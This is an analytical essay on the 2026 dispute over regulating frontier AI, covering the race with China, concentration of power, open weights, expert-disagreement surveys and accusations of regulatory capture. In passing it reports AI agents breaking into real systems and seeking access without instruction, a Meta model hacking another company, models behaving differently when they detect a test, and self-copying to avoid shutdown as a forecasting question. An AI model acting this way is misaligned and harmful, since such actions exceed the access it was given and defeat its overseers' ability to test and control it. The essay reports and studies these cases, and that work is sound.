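The share of deaths that AI would prevent is uncertain even for someone who expects superintelligence soon. New drugs need trials, and slowing the development of new frontier models wouldn't stop researchers from using the ones they already have. Zuckerberg wants regulators to approve treatments faster because he expects AI to discover drugs faster than regulators can test them. If he is right, approvals could hold back cures for some time after the models exist, and a short delay to the models would cause fewer deaths than if the cures were available immediately.

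Nobody can check these estimates before making the decision. To measure how much a delay reduced the risk, researchers would have to compare a world that waited with one that didn't. The formula helps people find out where they disagree, but someone who starts with a strong opinion about extinction will usually end with the same opinion.

### Losing to China

Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, thinks regulation could make the United States lose its lead in AI. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) quotes him complaining that America is "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. He wants the government to deal with particular risks but otherwise let developers build without permission, which he says is how America won the internet.

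Andreessen writes that it matters who leads because democracies with weak technology lose to their autocratic rivals, which makes everyone worse off. On this view, the United States would lose its power first, and then the people who depend on it for protection would lose their freedom.

In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay published on 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg argues that delaying American releases by even a month could add significant risk to American leadership. He says companies copy one another's innovations within months, so a two-month advantage is extremely valuable. He supports export controls on chips because they slow foreign laboratories down.

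But if companies can copy innovations within months, a country that falls a month behind should be able to catch up. The loss would be permanent only if the leader kept others from catching up, for instance by reaching recursive self-improvement first. Zuckerberg considers something like this possible. The China argument is therefore strongest if AI is about to improve itself very rapidly, which is also when a country would have the most reason to worry about controlling the AI it builds.

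The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group at Georgia Tech, complains that many people in the industry fear both extinction and China, although the two fears imply opposite policies. The group rejects both fears because chips, data and cloud services cross borders so freely that it sees a shared global market and no real national race.

That may put too much faith in trade. In an October 2024 interview for the Hoover Institution, Thiel recalled Norman Angell's *The Great Illusion*, a bestseller that argued in 1910, four years before the First World War, that trade and finance had made war between the great powers pointless.

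### Rival readings of Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios reports that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding, which is building the parts of a website or app that users see. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned on launch day that such results might overstate how reliably the model did real work. But the newsletter Interconnects' *Kimi K3* judged it a true frontier model and estimated that the best open or Chinese models were now perhaps three to five months behind, down from six to nine.

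Moonshot published the weights on 27 July (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Anyone can download them, but they take up 1.56 terabytes, so few people have the hardware to run them.

Almost everyone in the dispute found support for their position in K3. Sacks took it as a warning against approval rules. *As Washington panics about Chinese AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Huang called models like Kimi "excellent" and wanted Americans to embrace them. Zuckerberg also opposes restricting foreign open models. He wants the United States to loosen limits on training data and protect distillation so that American open models can become the best in the world.

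Executives at Anthropic and OpenAI instead privately warned officials that Chinese companies were catching up by illicitly distilling American models, according to the Internet Governance Project. Amodei's July proposals for testing and tighter controls reflect the same worry.

American rules can't explain how Moonshot's K3 caught up, which is a problem for Sacks's reading. In July no federal law required American companies to get approval before releasing a model. The White House didn't issue an order on reviewing frontier models until 2 June, and Moonshot had almost certainly begun training K3 before then. Stricter American rules could still help K3's successors.

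K3 is awkward for supporters of licensing, too, because a mandatory American test would not have stopped it. As Axios notes, American regulators can't directly control what a Chinese laboratory releases.

The evidence about export controls is even less clear. K3 may show that they failed, or China might have caught up sooner without them, and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. But the smaller gap weakens any plan, like Amodei's, that relies on an American lead. If Interconnects' estimate is right, the United States could not slow down much on its own without falling behind.

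### Power in a few hands

In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Zuckerberg said that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks other people talk about. On this view, the existential threat is that people would lose the power to direct their own lives and keep governments and companies in check.

He asks readers to imagine that only one person has a superintelligent lawyer. That person could win in court even when they were wrong, but if everyone had such a lawyer, trials would be fairer than they are now. He makes the same argument about hacking. One person with superintelligent hacking skills could break into almost anything, but if everyone had those skills, they would find and fix the weaknesses in their own systems.

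He applies the same reasoning to the risk of extinction. He argues that no single superintelligence could be aligned with everyone, because people disagree about what is good. He would rather have many agents, each aligned with a different person or business, that compete and restrain one another. He thinks the most dangerous thing a laboratory could do is train a powerful model and keep it for itself.

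The lawyer example works because a court gives each side a chance to answer. In a biological attack, a single attacker could release a disease before anyone had developed and distributed a vaccine, even if the defenders had equally good AI. Zuckerberg admits that there are few precedents for judging this risk. He wants governments to control dangerous materials and speed up cures, and he would change his approach if harmful examples began to emerge. The controls on materials are sensible, but the first harmful example could be a pandemic that kills millions.

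He responds to the fear of losing control by arguing that people won't trust agents with sensitive tasks unless the agents serve their interests. He concludes that if billions of people use them, developers will have solved alignment to individuals. But users mostly see how an agent handles ordinary requests. They could trust it for years without learning how it would behave if it had the chance to escape control, and researchers already know that models can behave differently when they detect a test.

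Zuckerberg also acknowledges that his balance might not last. A self-improving system could learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same amount of power, and then outweigh everyone else combined while using a fraction of the world's computers. He proposes that Meta and other companies build enough computing capacity to keep up in self-improvement and still devote most of it to people's own goals. He thinks the laboratories should coordinate if a self-improving AI shows signs of harmful behaviour, although he refused a coordinated slowdown a month later.

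Under this plan people would direct their agents, but a few large companies would still own the computers. Users would bid for extra computing power at auction, so richer users could get more intelligence. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg’s AI Future* criticises the essay for treating Meta's preferred design as proof that the problem of concentration is solved. Zuckerberg does offer some checks on Meta. Its independent directors will approve its criteria for safe releases and review whether each model meets them, and users will have a private mode that even Meta can't see into.

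Fortune (2026) notes that the essay appeared days after a Meta model hacked another company. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute responded by calling on governments to facilitate a pause in advanced AI development.

Huang's open-weights letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), makes a related argument about safety. It warns that closed models can be breached or fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. With open models, many researchers can look for faults and develop safeguards. But the letter concedes that modified versions are hard to trace, and if researchers find a fault, they can't make anyone stop using the old version.

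Some recent evidence supports the fear of government control. In its June order, the White House said it was not creating mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone until the government lifted the restriction on 30 June. The Internet Governance Project reports complaints that the new reviews had no written standards and no appeal. The episode shows that officials can use their power over AI abruptly. But they did so without a licensing law, and a law with narrow grounds for blocking a model and a right of appeal might restrain them more than the present arrangement does.

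### Thiel and the one-world state

Thiel, who co-founded the data-analysis company Palantir, takes the fear of centralised power furthest. In the Hoover interview he accepted that AI and other technologies could be very dangerous, but he worried more about the government people might create to control them. He describes the choice as one between Armageddon and the Antichrist. He says the Antichrist would take over the world by constantly talking about Armageddon and promising "peace and safety".

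He also makes a practical argument that doesn't depend on theology. To stop everyone from programming dangerous AI, he says, a government would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". If that government ruled the world, its critics would have nowhere to go. He thinks abandoning growth would also be dangerous, because people would fight over a fixed amount of wealth and politics would become more autocratic.

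d'Ancona, in *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist*, quotes a later podcast in which Thiel proposed that anyone who discusses existential risks should include a one-world state among them. In 2026 Thiel returned to the subject with Sam Wolfe in First Things' *The Pope and the Antichrist*, which describes a "totalitarian peace and safety" that comes before the apocalypse.

In *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, Lichtenberg (2026) objects that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate his companies. Thiel portrays campaigners such as Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky as unwitting foot soldiers of the Antichrist. Lichtenberg accepts that Thiel may be sincere, but thinks this view makes debate impossible, because nobody can discuss the details of a regulation in good faith with someone who thinks it serves ultimate evil.

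How much surveillance a ban would need depends on how hard it is to build powerful AI. As long as a frontier model requires an enormous data centre, inspectors can monitor data centres instead of individuals' keystrokes. If developers became 100 times more efficient, as Zuckerberg imagines, much smaller groups could build such a model, and a government would have to watch far more people. Thiel's argument is therefore strong against a permanent worldwide ban, but much weaker against the proposals of Amodei or Hassabis, who want an American body to test a small number of models.

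Thiel ranks world government above Armageddon partly because hardly anyone else worries about world government. That may be a reason to give it some attention, but it isn't evidence of how likely world government is.

### Startups and open developers

Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, campaigns for startups under the name "Little Tech". It argues that safety tests, compliance staff and alignment research cost a small company a much larger share of its income than Google or OpenAI. Vox reports that accelerationists expect these requirements to make it much harder for startups to compete. In the open-weights letter, companies including Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator add that startups can use open models without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task.

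Exempting small developers from a law would address the complaint about paperwork but do little for open development, because many startups build on large models that somebody else has released. Amodei's June plan would apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and few startups come near the frontier. But if a licensing body refused to let Meta publish the weights of a model, the startups that had planned to use it would suffer even though the law didn't apply to them.

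The argument that regulation would kill startups is the weakest of these as a claim about survival. Startups often fail, and a failure mainly harms the company's owners and employees. It would matter much more if rules left only two or three companies able to build or offer powerful AI, but then the danger would be the concentration of power that Zuckerberg warns about.

The signatories had commercial reasons to care. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* notes that none of the original 25 sold access to a closed frontier model, though Google and OpenAI joined later. The letter came four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, which many American startups could otherwise use cheaply. Andreessen's interests are more mixed because he has also invested in OpenAI.

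### People who reject the premise

LeCun can oppose regulation without claiming that it would cause a catastrophe of its own, because he doesn't accept that AI is likely to wipe out humanity. He has long argued that evolution gave people their drive to dominate, and that machines will lack it unless someone builds it in. He sees hardly any benefit in a rule against rogue superintelligence, so for him even modest harm to research is a good reason to oppose one.

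Yudkowsky and Soares would answer with their argument that power helps with almost any goal, and the Hugging Face agents did seek access without any apparent drive to dominate. But this doesn't show that a machine would seek enough power to kill everyone.

Scepticism also weakens some of the arguments against regulation. Someone who expects AI to remain an ordinary tool can dismiss the risk of extinction, but has little reason to think that AI would soon prevent half of all deaths or decide which country dominates the world. In the break-even calculation, both the harm and the benefit of a delay become small. The Internet Governance Project is fairly consistent here, since it doubts both the race with China and the danger of extinction.

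Andreessen expects an "intelligence takeoff" that will expand human abilities to "unimagined heights", and his estimate of the lives at stake depends on it, so he can't dismiss the risk by doubting that AI will become that powerful. He has to explain why it would remain under human control, and in the manifesto he mostly just asserts that the machines work for us.

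## What do surveys and structured debates reveal about the disagreement?

People on the two sides of the AI risk debate mostly accept the same facts about today's systems, and neither side wants humanity to go extinct. According to the best studies of the debate, they disagree about how more capable systems will behave and whether people could recover from a failure. But most of these studies focused on how dangerous AI is, not what governments should do about it, and hardly any included the people who run AI companies.

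### Tool or agent?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and about 10% replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics.

Their answers formed two clusters. People who expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that anyone could switch off a misbehaving system and that catastrophic risks were overstated. Field calls this outlook "AI as controllable tool". People with the other outlook, "AI as uncontrollable agent", expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and think researchers should worry about catastrophe.

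The two clusters seem to reflect different concepts of AI, since one compares it to software and the other to a new species. Each cluster is a set of answers that tend to go together, and the respondents didn't form two separate groups. On whether AI will be a tool without goals, the average answer was almost exactly in the middle of a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of about 1, which is too small for a sample split between the extremes.

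The table shows average agreement by occupation, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
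| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field also asked when people should build AGI, defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Most safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon". Industry respondents were more divided, and about 36% preferred rapid development. Academics were also divided.

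These comparisons are based on very few people, probably seven safety researchers and fourteen people from industry, because every average in the safety column is a multiple of one-seventh and every average in the industry column is a multiple of one-fourteenth. The 36% would then be five people. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which paid for the survey.

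Of the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated. At least a fifth of respondents must therefore have agreed with both statements, which is a reasonable position. Industry respondents were the most likely to call the risks overstated, but they also disagreed most strongly with the claim that safety work wastes time. The 77% figure shows that most respondents took the subject seriously, but it doesn't show that they wanted a law.

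### Does unfamiliarity make people less worried?

Many respondents didn't know the vocabulary of AI safety. For example, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that power helps with almost any goal, and it is central to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. Among people who knew about scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

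Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. That is possible, but the correlation between familiarity and worry doesn't show it. Worry could lead to familiarity, because people who fear AI have more reason to read about the danger than people who find it far-fetched. Or people could pick up both the worry and the vocabulary by joining the same community. The safety researchers in the sample would produce some correlation by themselves, since they know the terms and are worried.

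Familiarity with instrumental convergence also correlated only weakly (−0.23) with the belief that risks are overstated, accounting for about 5% of the variation in that belief. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning itself, so a sceptic could argue instead that they may fear AI because they don't build it.

Field ran an experiment that could in principle separate cause from correlation. Each respondent read a randomly assigned passage, either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions barely changed, and the passages didn't have significantly different effects. But only 87 people completed this stage, and the reading took less than five minutes.

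### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a much longer test held earlier, in April and May 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people make predictions, brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and the other two were experts in the field. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other effective altruists.

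The participants spent eight weeks trying to understand the disagreement and find events before 2030 that would reduce it. They read, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that would keep the world economy or population tiny for at least a million years. The table gives each group's median answers.

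| | Concerned | Sceptics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before the debate | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, after the debate | 20% | 0.12% |
| Chance that AI will outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| Chance of extinction or another very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

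The concerned group's estimate moved by five percentage points, partly for reasons other than persuasion. Six members lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the growing attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

The sceptics spent about two working weeks on the subject and could summarise the other side's arguments well, but they barely changed their minds. This is strong evidence that unfamiliarity doesn't fully explain the disagreement. However, most of them were forecasters rather than machine learning researchers, so Field's respondents might react differently. The institute also chose people who disagreed, so the gap between the groups is larger than the typical disagreement.

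The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters with subject experts on 38 questions about AI and other threats, taken from a larger 2022 tournament. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate. Even a clear difference wouldn't have settled which group better predicts the risk of extinction from AI, because nobody has a record of predicting extinction.

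### What would have changed their minds?

The participants called a question a "crux" if its answer would change their estimates of the risk. A simple equation limits how much a crux can do. If U is the catastrophe and C is some earlier event, then

P(U) = P(C) × P(U given C) + P(not C) × P(U given not C)

Suppose someone puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of reassuring news that would lower their estimate to 6.2%. To be consistent, they must raise their estimate to 29.7% if the news doesn't come. A useful crux is a question whose answer is uncertain and whose possible answers would each change people's estimates substantially.

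One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Sceptics would become more worried if this happened, and the concerned would be reassured if it didn't. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for a typical pair of opponents, the answer would on average narrow the gap only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, leaving nearly 95% of the disagreement.

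Otherwise the groups wanted different evidence. The concerned participants cared most about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics wanted evidence of AI seeking power harmfully or of people developing new lethal technologies. The economic effects of AI and many measures of its capabilities would have changed neither group's views much. Faster progress on benchmarks may therefore do little to resolve the dispute, although people often argue as if it would.

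The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident resembles the evidence the sceptics asked for, because agents broke into real systems without anyone telling them to. It doesn't clearly meet the conditions of the METR question, since people stopped the agents. Asking the same 22 people again would be worthwhile. Amodei reasons more like the sceptics here than like the concerned group, which gave more weight to long theoretical arguments.

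The numbers reflected different starting assumptions. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, so rapid extinction is unlikely. Concerned participants started from the fact that humans drove many large mammals extinct on most continents, and expected a more intelligent species to be dangerous to a less intelligent one. Neither assumption is silly, but it is hard to see what evidence before 2030 could overturn either.

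Some sceptics thought the numerical gap shouldn't matter for policy. One said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying deserved the same response as a 25% chance. But the median sceptic's estimate was far below 1%. In the previous section, a one-year delay to an AI that would prevent half of all deaths had to reduce the risk by 0.38 percentage points to break even. That is more than three times the median sceptic's estimate, so that sceptic should reject the delay even if it made AI perfectly safe, at least if they count only people now alive. Someone who estimates the risk at 20% could easily accept it.

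### Facts, forecasts and values

The adversarial collaboration needed months of work from a few volunteers. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) instead looked for the points of dispute in existing interviews. The September 2026 revision of their study, first posted in December 2025, covers 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, from April 2018 to March 2026.

Three language models did most of the analysis. They extracted each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, including unstated premises that the conclusions required. Then they paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for claims that couldn't both be true. Finally, they separated "root" disagreements from those that would disappear if a root disagreement were resolved.

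On existential risk, the researchers paired 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones, which made 9,182 pairs after they removed guests paired with themselves. The two conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs. The table shows the kinds of claims the guests made and the kinds they disagreed about. Definitions make up the rest.

| Kind of claim | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
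| --- | --- | --- |
| Causes and effects | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements were over forecasts or over cause and effect. The study compares LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. LeCun expects capabilities to arrive gradually and people to develop countermeasures, as they have with earlier technologies. He also thinks everyone will have AI assistants that can block attacks by other AIs. Yampolskiy replies that a safety system would have to work without fault for a century or more, and that humanity could not recover from extinction. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast the danger will grow and whether people could recover from a failure.

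Field found a conceptual divide, while Koçak and colleagues found few disputes over definitions, but this may be mostly a difference in labels. When Koçak and colleagues grouped the arguments about existential risk, the main contrast was between AI as something its makers design and can control, and AI as a process whose abilities and failures go beyond what people can foresee. That is very close to Field's distinction between AI as a tool and AI as an agent, but Koçak and colleagues classify such beliefs as claims about causes, not definitions.

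These results have some limitations. Podcast guests chosen by one host are an unusual sample, and the thousands of pairs come from only 193 conclusions. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, which supports the extraction but not the later sorting of disagreements into types. Two of the three models came from Anthropic and OpenAI, which are parties to the dispute.

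The finding about values is also narrower than it looks. Almost nobody welcomes extinction, so a debate about whether it will happen was unlikely to reveal much conflict over values. Such conflict appears once someone proposes a slowdown, because people must weigh patients who die waiting for cures against future generations, and the power of governments against the power of companies. There is a hint of this in the same study's debate about jobs, where Altman and the investor Ray Dalio agreed that AI would eliminate jobs but disagreed about what society owes the people who lose out when the change is good on average.

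### What experts predicted in 2026

Older surveys are now mainly of historical interest. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers' median date for an even chance of human-level AI moved from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 in a 2023 survey. Researchers in the 2023 survey also estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median estimate was 5%, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

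Survey results depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% to a nearly identical question, which the audience at a Harvard event answered before the discussion began. People who attend a debate about extinction are probably more worried about it than most, though AI had also advanced a lot by then.

The best recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public for predictions every month. In April and May 2026, the panel forecast when most of its own members would agree that AGI exists. AGI here meant AI that outperforms the best tenth of professionals on nearly all non-physical tasks in every occupation, at no more than five times the cost. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026)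 reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100 and, if it happens, a median date of 2050.

That is decades later than most executives' forecasts, partly because the definition is so strict. But the panel has also been slow to anticipate progress. Its median expert thought AI would reach 80% reliability on eight-hour software tasks by 2030. Before the survey closed, METR reported that Claude Mythos Preview could do three-hour tasks at that reliability. If task length at 80% reliability has grown at the rate METR found in November for 50% reliability, going from three hours to eight would take about five months.

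The next survey, in May and June, asked about the risk of an AI catastrophe, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defined as AI killing more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. How fast people expect AI to progress can therefore affect how much danger they see. Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress leaves less time to adapt, but they disagreed, as LeCun and Yampolskiy did about recovery, over whether smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before a catastrophe.

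The experts also took the fear of lost freedom seriously. The median expert estimated that, if progress is rapid, there is roughly a 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040.

Other experts were far more alarmed. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, which collected judgements from 272 participants over several rounds. For each of 18 of the 24 AI risks, they estimated a more than 10% chance of a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would exceed 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. The risks surely overlap, so the implied chance is lower. Still, the other panel's answers imply only about a 15% chance by 2031 of an AI event that causes $100 billion in damage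 or kills just 50 people. Both groups can be well calibrated only if the risks overlap almost completely.

A single percentage can mix chance with ignorance. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. Someone asked how confident they are that a star will come up could answer one in six, since only one star is certain, but if asked whether a star could come up, they might answer four in six. Two people who know the same things about the die could therefore give very different numbers.

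Most of these forecasts don't measure what people want. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a November survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That survey is closer to the policy dispute, although "slowing" could mean anything from Amodei's waiting period to a long international moratorium.

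### The people nobody surveys

Few participants in any of this research work at frontier companies. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 57 of the 277 experts in the panel's second survey worked in industry, a much wider category than frontier laboratories. Many more company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but that was a petition, not a survey.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven who worked at frontier companies and four who used to. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. Almost everyone favoured transparency, but the researchers were split over "red lines", limits that should trigger a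 major response from developers or governments.

Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the best models for coding and research for themselves. A startup founder disagreed, saying that laboratories must show investors revenue and that "holding a model back is expensive". If the majority is right, a law that covers only public releases would miss some of the most important systems, which supports Amodei's later proposal to regulate internal use.

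The interviews are better evidence of how insiders reason than of how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, whom they found by looking for researchers who had worked on self-improving AI and through personal contacts and recommendations. All eleven current and former company employees were research scientists, so none was interviewed as an executive who decides what a company releases or which laws it supports.

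The podcast study does include chief executives such as Altman, but it covers only what they chose to say in public. Surveying them anonymously would be difficult because so few people run frontier companies that readers could probably guess who said what. Researchers could still ask them openly what would change their minds, as Rosenberg and colleagues asked their participants. Zuckerberg and Amodei have said they would change course if AI proved dangerous enough, and their promises would be easier to judge if they described the evidence that would persuade them.

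## Are the safety warnings a bid for regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture happens when regulation serves the firms it should restrain. Critics accuse Anthropic, and lately OpenAI, of seeking it by frightening people about AI. Anthropic's leaders probably believe their own warnings, because they have sometimes accepted losses to act on them. But a company can believe in a rule and still profit from it, and some parts of the current proposals deserve suspicion no matter who made them.

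### How capture would work

Compliance has fixed costs, which take a larger share of a small company's revenue. Suppose that audits and paperwork cost every developer $10 million a year. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, according to Kahn's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (2026), so it would pay about 0.015% of that. A startup with $20 million in revenue would pay half. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) contrasts audits with liability for harm, which grows with what a product does and so would cost Anthropic more than a startup. (The columnist, Erick Erickson, says that Anthropic's Claude wrote nearly all of it.) But liability can also favor large companies, since a lawsuit that Anthropic could easily survive might bankrupt a small one.

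A licensing agency can keep newcomers out even if it charges them nothing, because it may take too long or design its tests around the products of companies it already knows. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, gives the example of credit ratings in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published in September 2026. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission gave three rating firms official status but never published criteria for joining them. Gomez says there were still only three 25 years later. The companies that issued bonds also paid for the ratings, and the rating firms later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis.

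Established companies also have expertise that regulators need. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, reports that Anthropic and the data company Scale AI worked with government AI safety institutes on testing and standards. But a regulator that learns how the models work mostly from the companies may come to see the problem as they do.

Restrictions on open-weight models could be worth more to the leading companies than any of this. A business that can download a nearly equivalent model has less reason to pay Anthropic or OpenAI, so open models limit what they can charge. If a law kept such models off the market, the closed developers could raise their prices without receiving anything that looked like a subsidy.

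### What Sacks says

Sacks made his best-known accusation in October 2025, in reply to a post by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes him as saying that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups.

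The dispute seems to have grown out of SB 53, a California law that requires AI developers to be more open about safety and protects whistleblowers. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture* notes that Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly. Clark replied that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, and called it "very bizarre" that other companies didn't voice their disagreements too.

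In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said, on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, that Anthropic wanted only itself and the government to decide who could use very powerful AI. Sacks repeated his charge of regulatory capture. Amodei replied to Baker that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow frontier companies down and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it has backed exempt companies whose revenue or training spending is below a certain level. Amodei accepted that AI tends to concentrate economic power, because training and running powerful models takes so much computing, but denied that only one or a few companies would survive.

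Amodei's post did not satisfy Sacks, who responded that a regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the American driver-licensing offices notorious for their queues. Kahn reports that Sacks predicted models would wait in line for approval while China's developers went ahead. Sacks said that Amodei considers frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks himself considers it "too powerful to centralize".

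On 12 September, the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Sacks told them to go ahead, writing that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence "is for you to agree not to build it" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). But he told them to stop asking for both an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel" and an approval process that would replace product liability. If they insisted on their own regulatory framework, he added, people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

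Sacks is right that each company can slow down without a new law. However, his advice that they agree to slow down conflicts with his refusal of an antitrust waiver, because such an agreement could be illegal without one.

Sacks is open to some regulation. In an interview on 14 September, he said that standards for transparency and auditing would be a good idea if the auditors were truly independent, according to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. He called the industry a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic, and said it felt as if the two companies were bargaining with the government over their basic duty to make safe products. He and Amodei therefore agree on more than their insults suggest, and disagree mainly about whether the government should be able to block a model and whether competitors may coordinate.

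### Gomez and Karpf

Gomez writes that "AI needs guardrails", and that companies should worry that cyberattacks are becoming cheaper faster than defences are improving. But he objects to who would write the rules. He thinks a few dominant Silicon Valley companies want to set standards for the whole world and decide how fast the technology advances, with an exemption from competition law. He compares them to the rating agencies and also to European carmakers, which won an antitrust exemption in 1985 by arguing that cars were too complex and dangerous to let just anyone sell and service them.

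The rating agencies are a good comparison for an evaluator that depends on fees from the companies it judges, but a less apt one for a government agency that does its own tests. Gomez also has an interest in the outcome, because Cohere sells AI to banks, telecommunications companies and defence ministries, and competes with the companies he calls a cartel.

Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere, but objects that Amodei's concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions" and that people can't rely on any industry to restrain itself. Karpf writes that Amodei mostly asks the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, which would give it an advantage over companies that don't.

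Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of what Anthropic's employees earn, he expects them eventually to apply for jobs there. If they earn as much, he expects the money to come from people who have invested in the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

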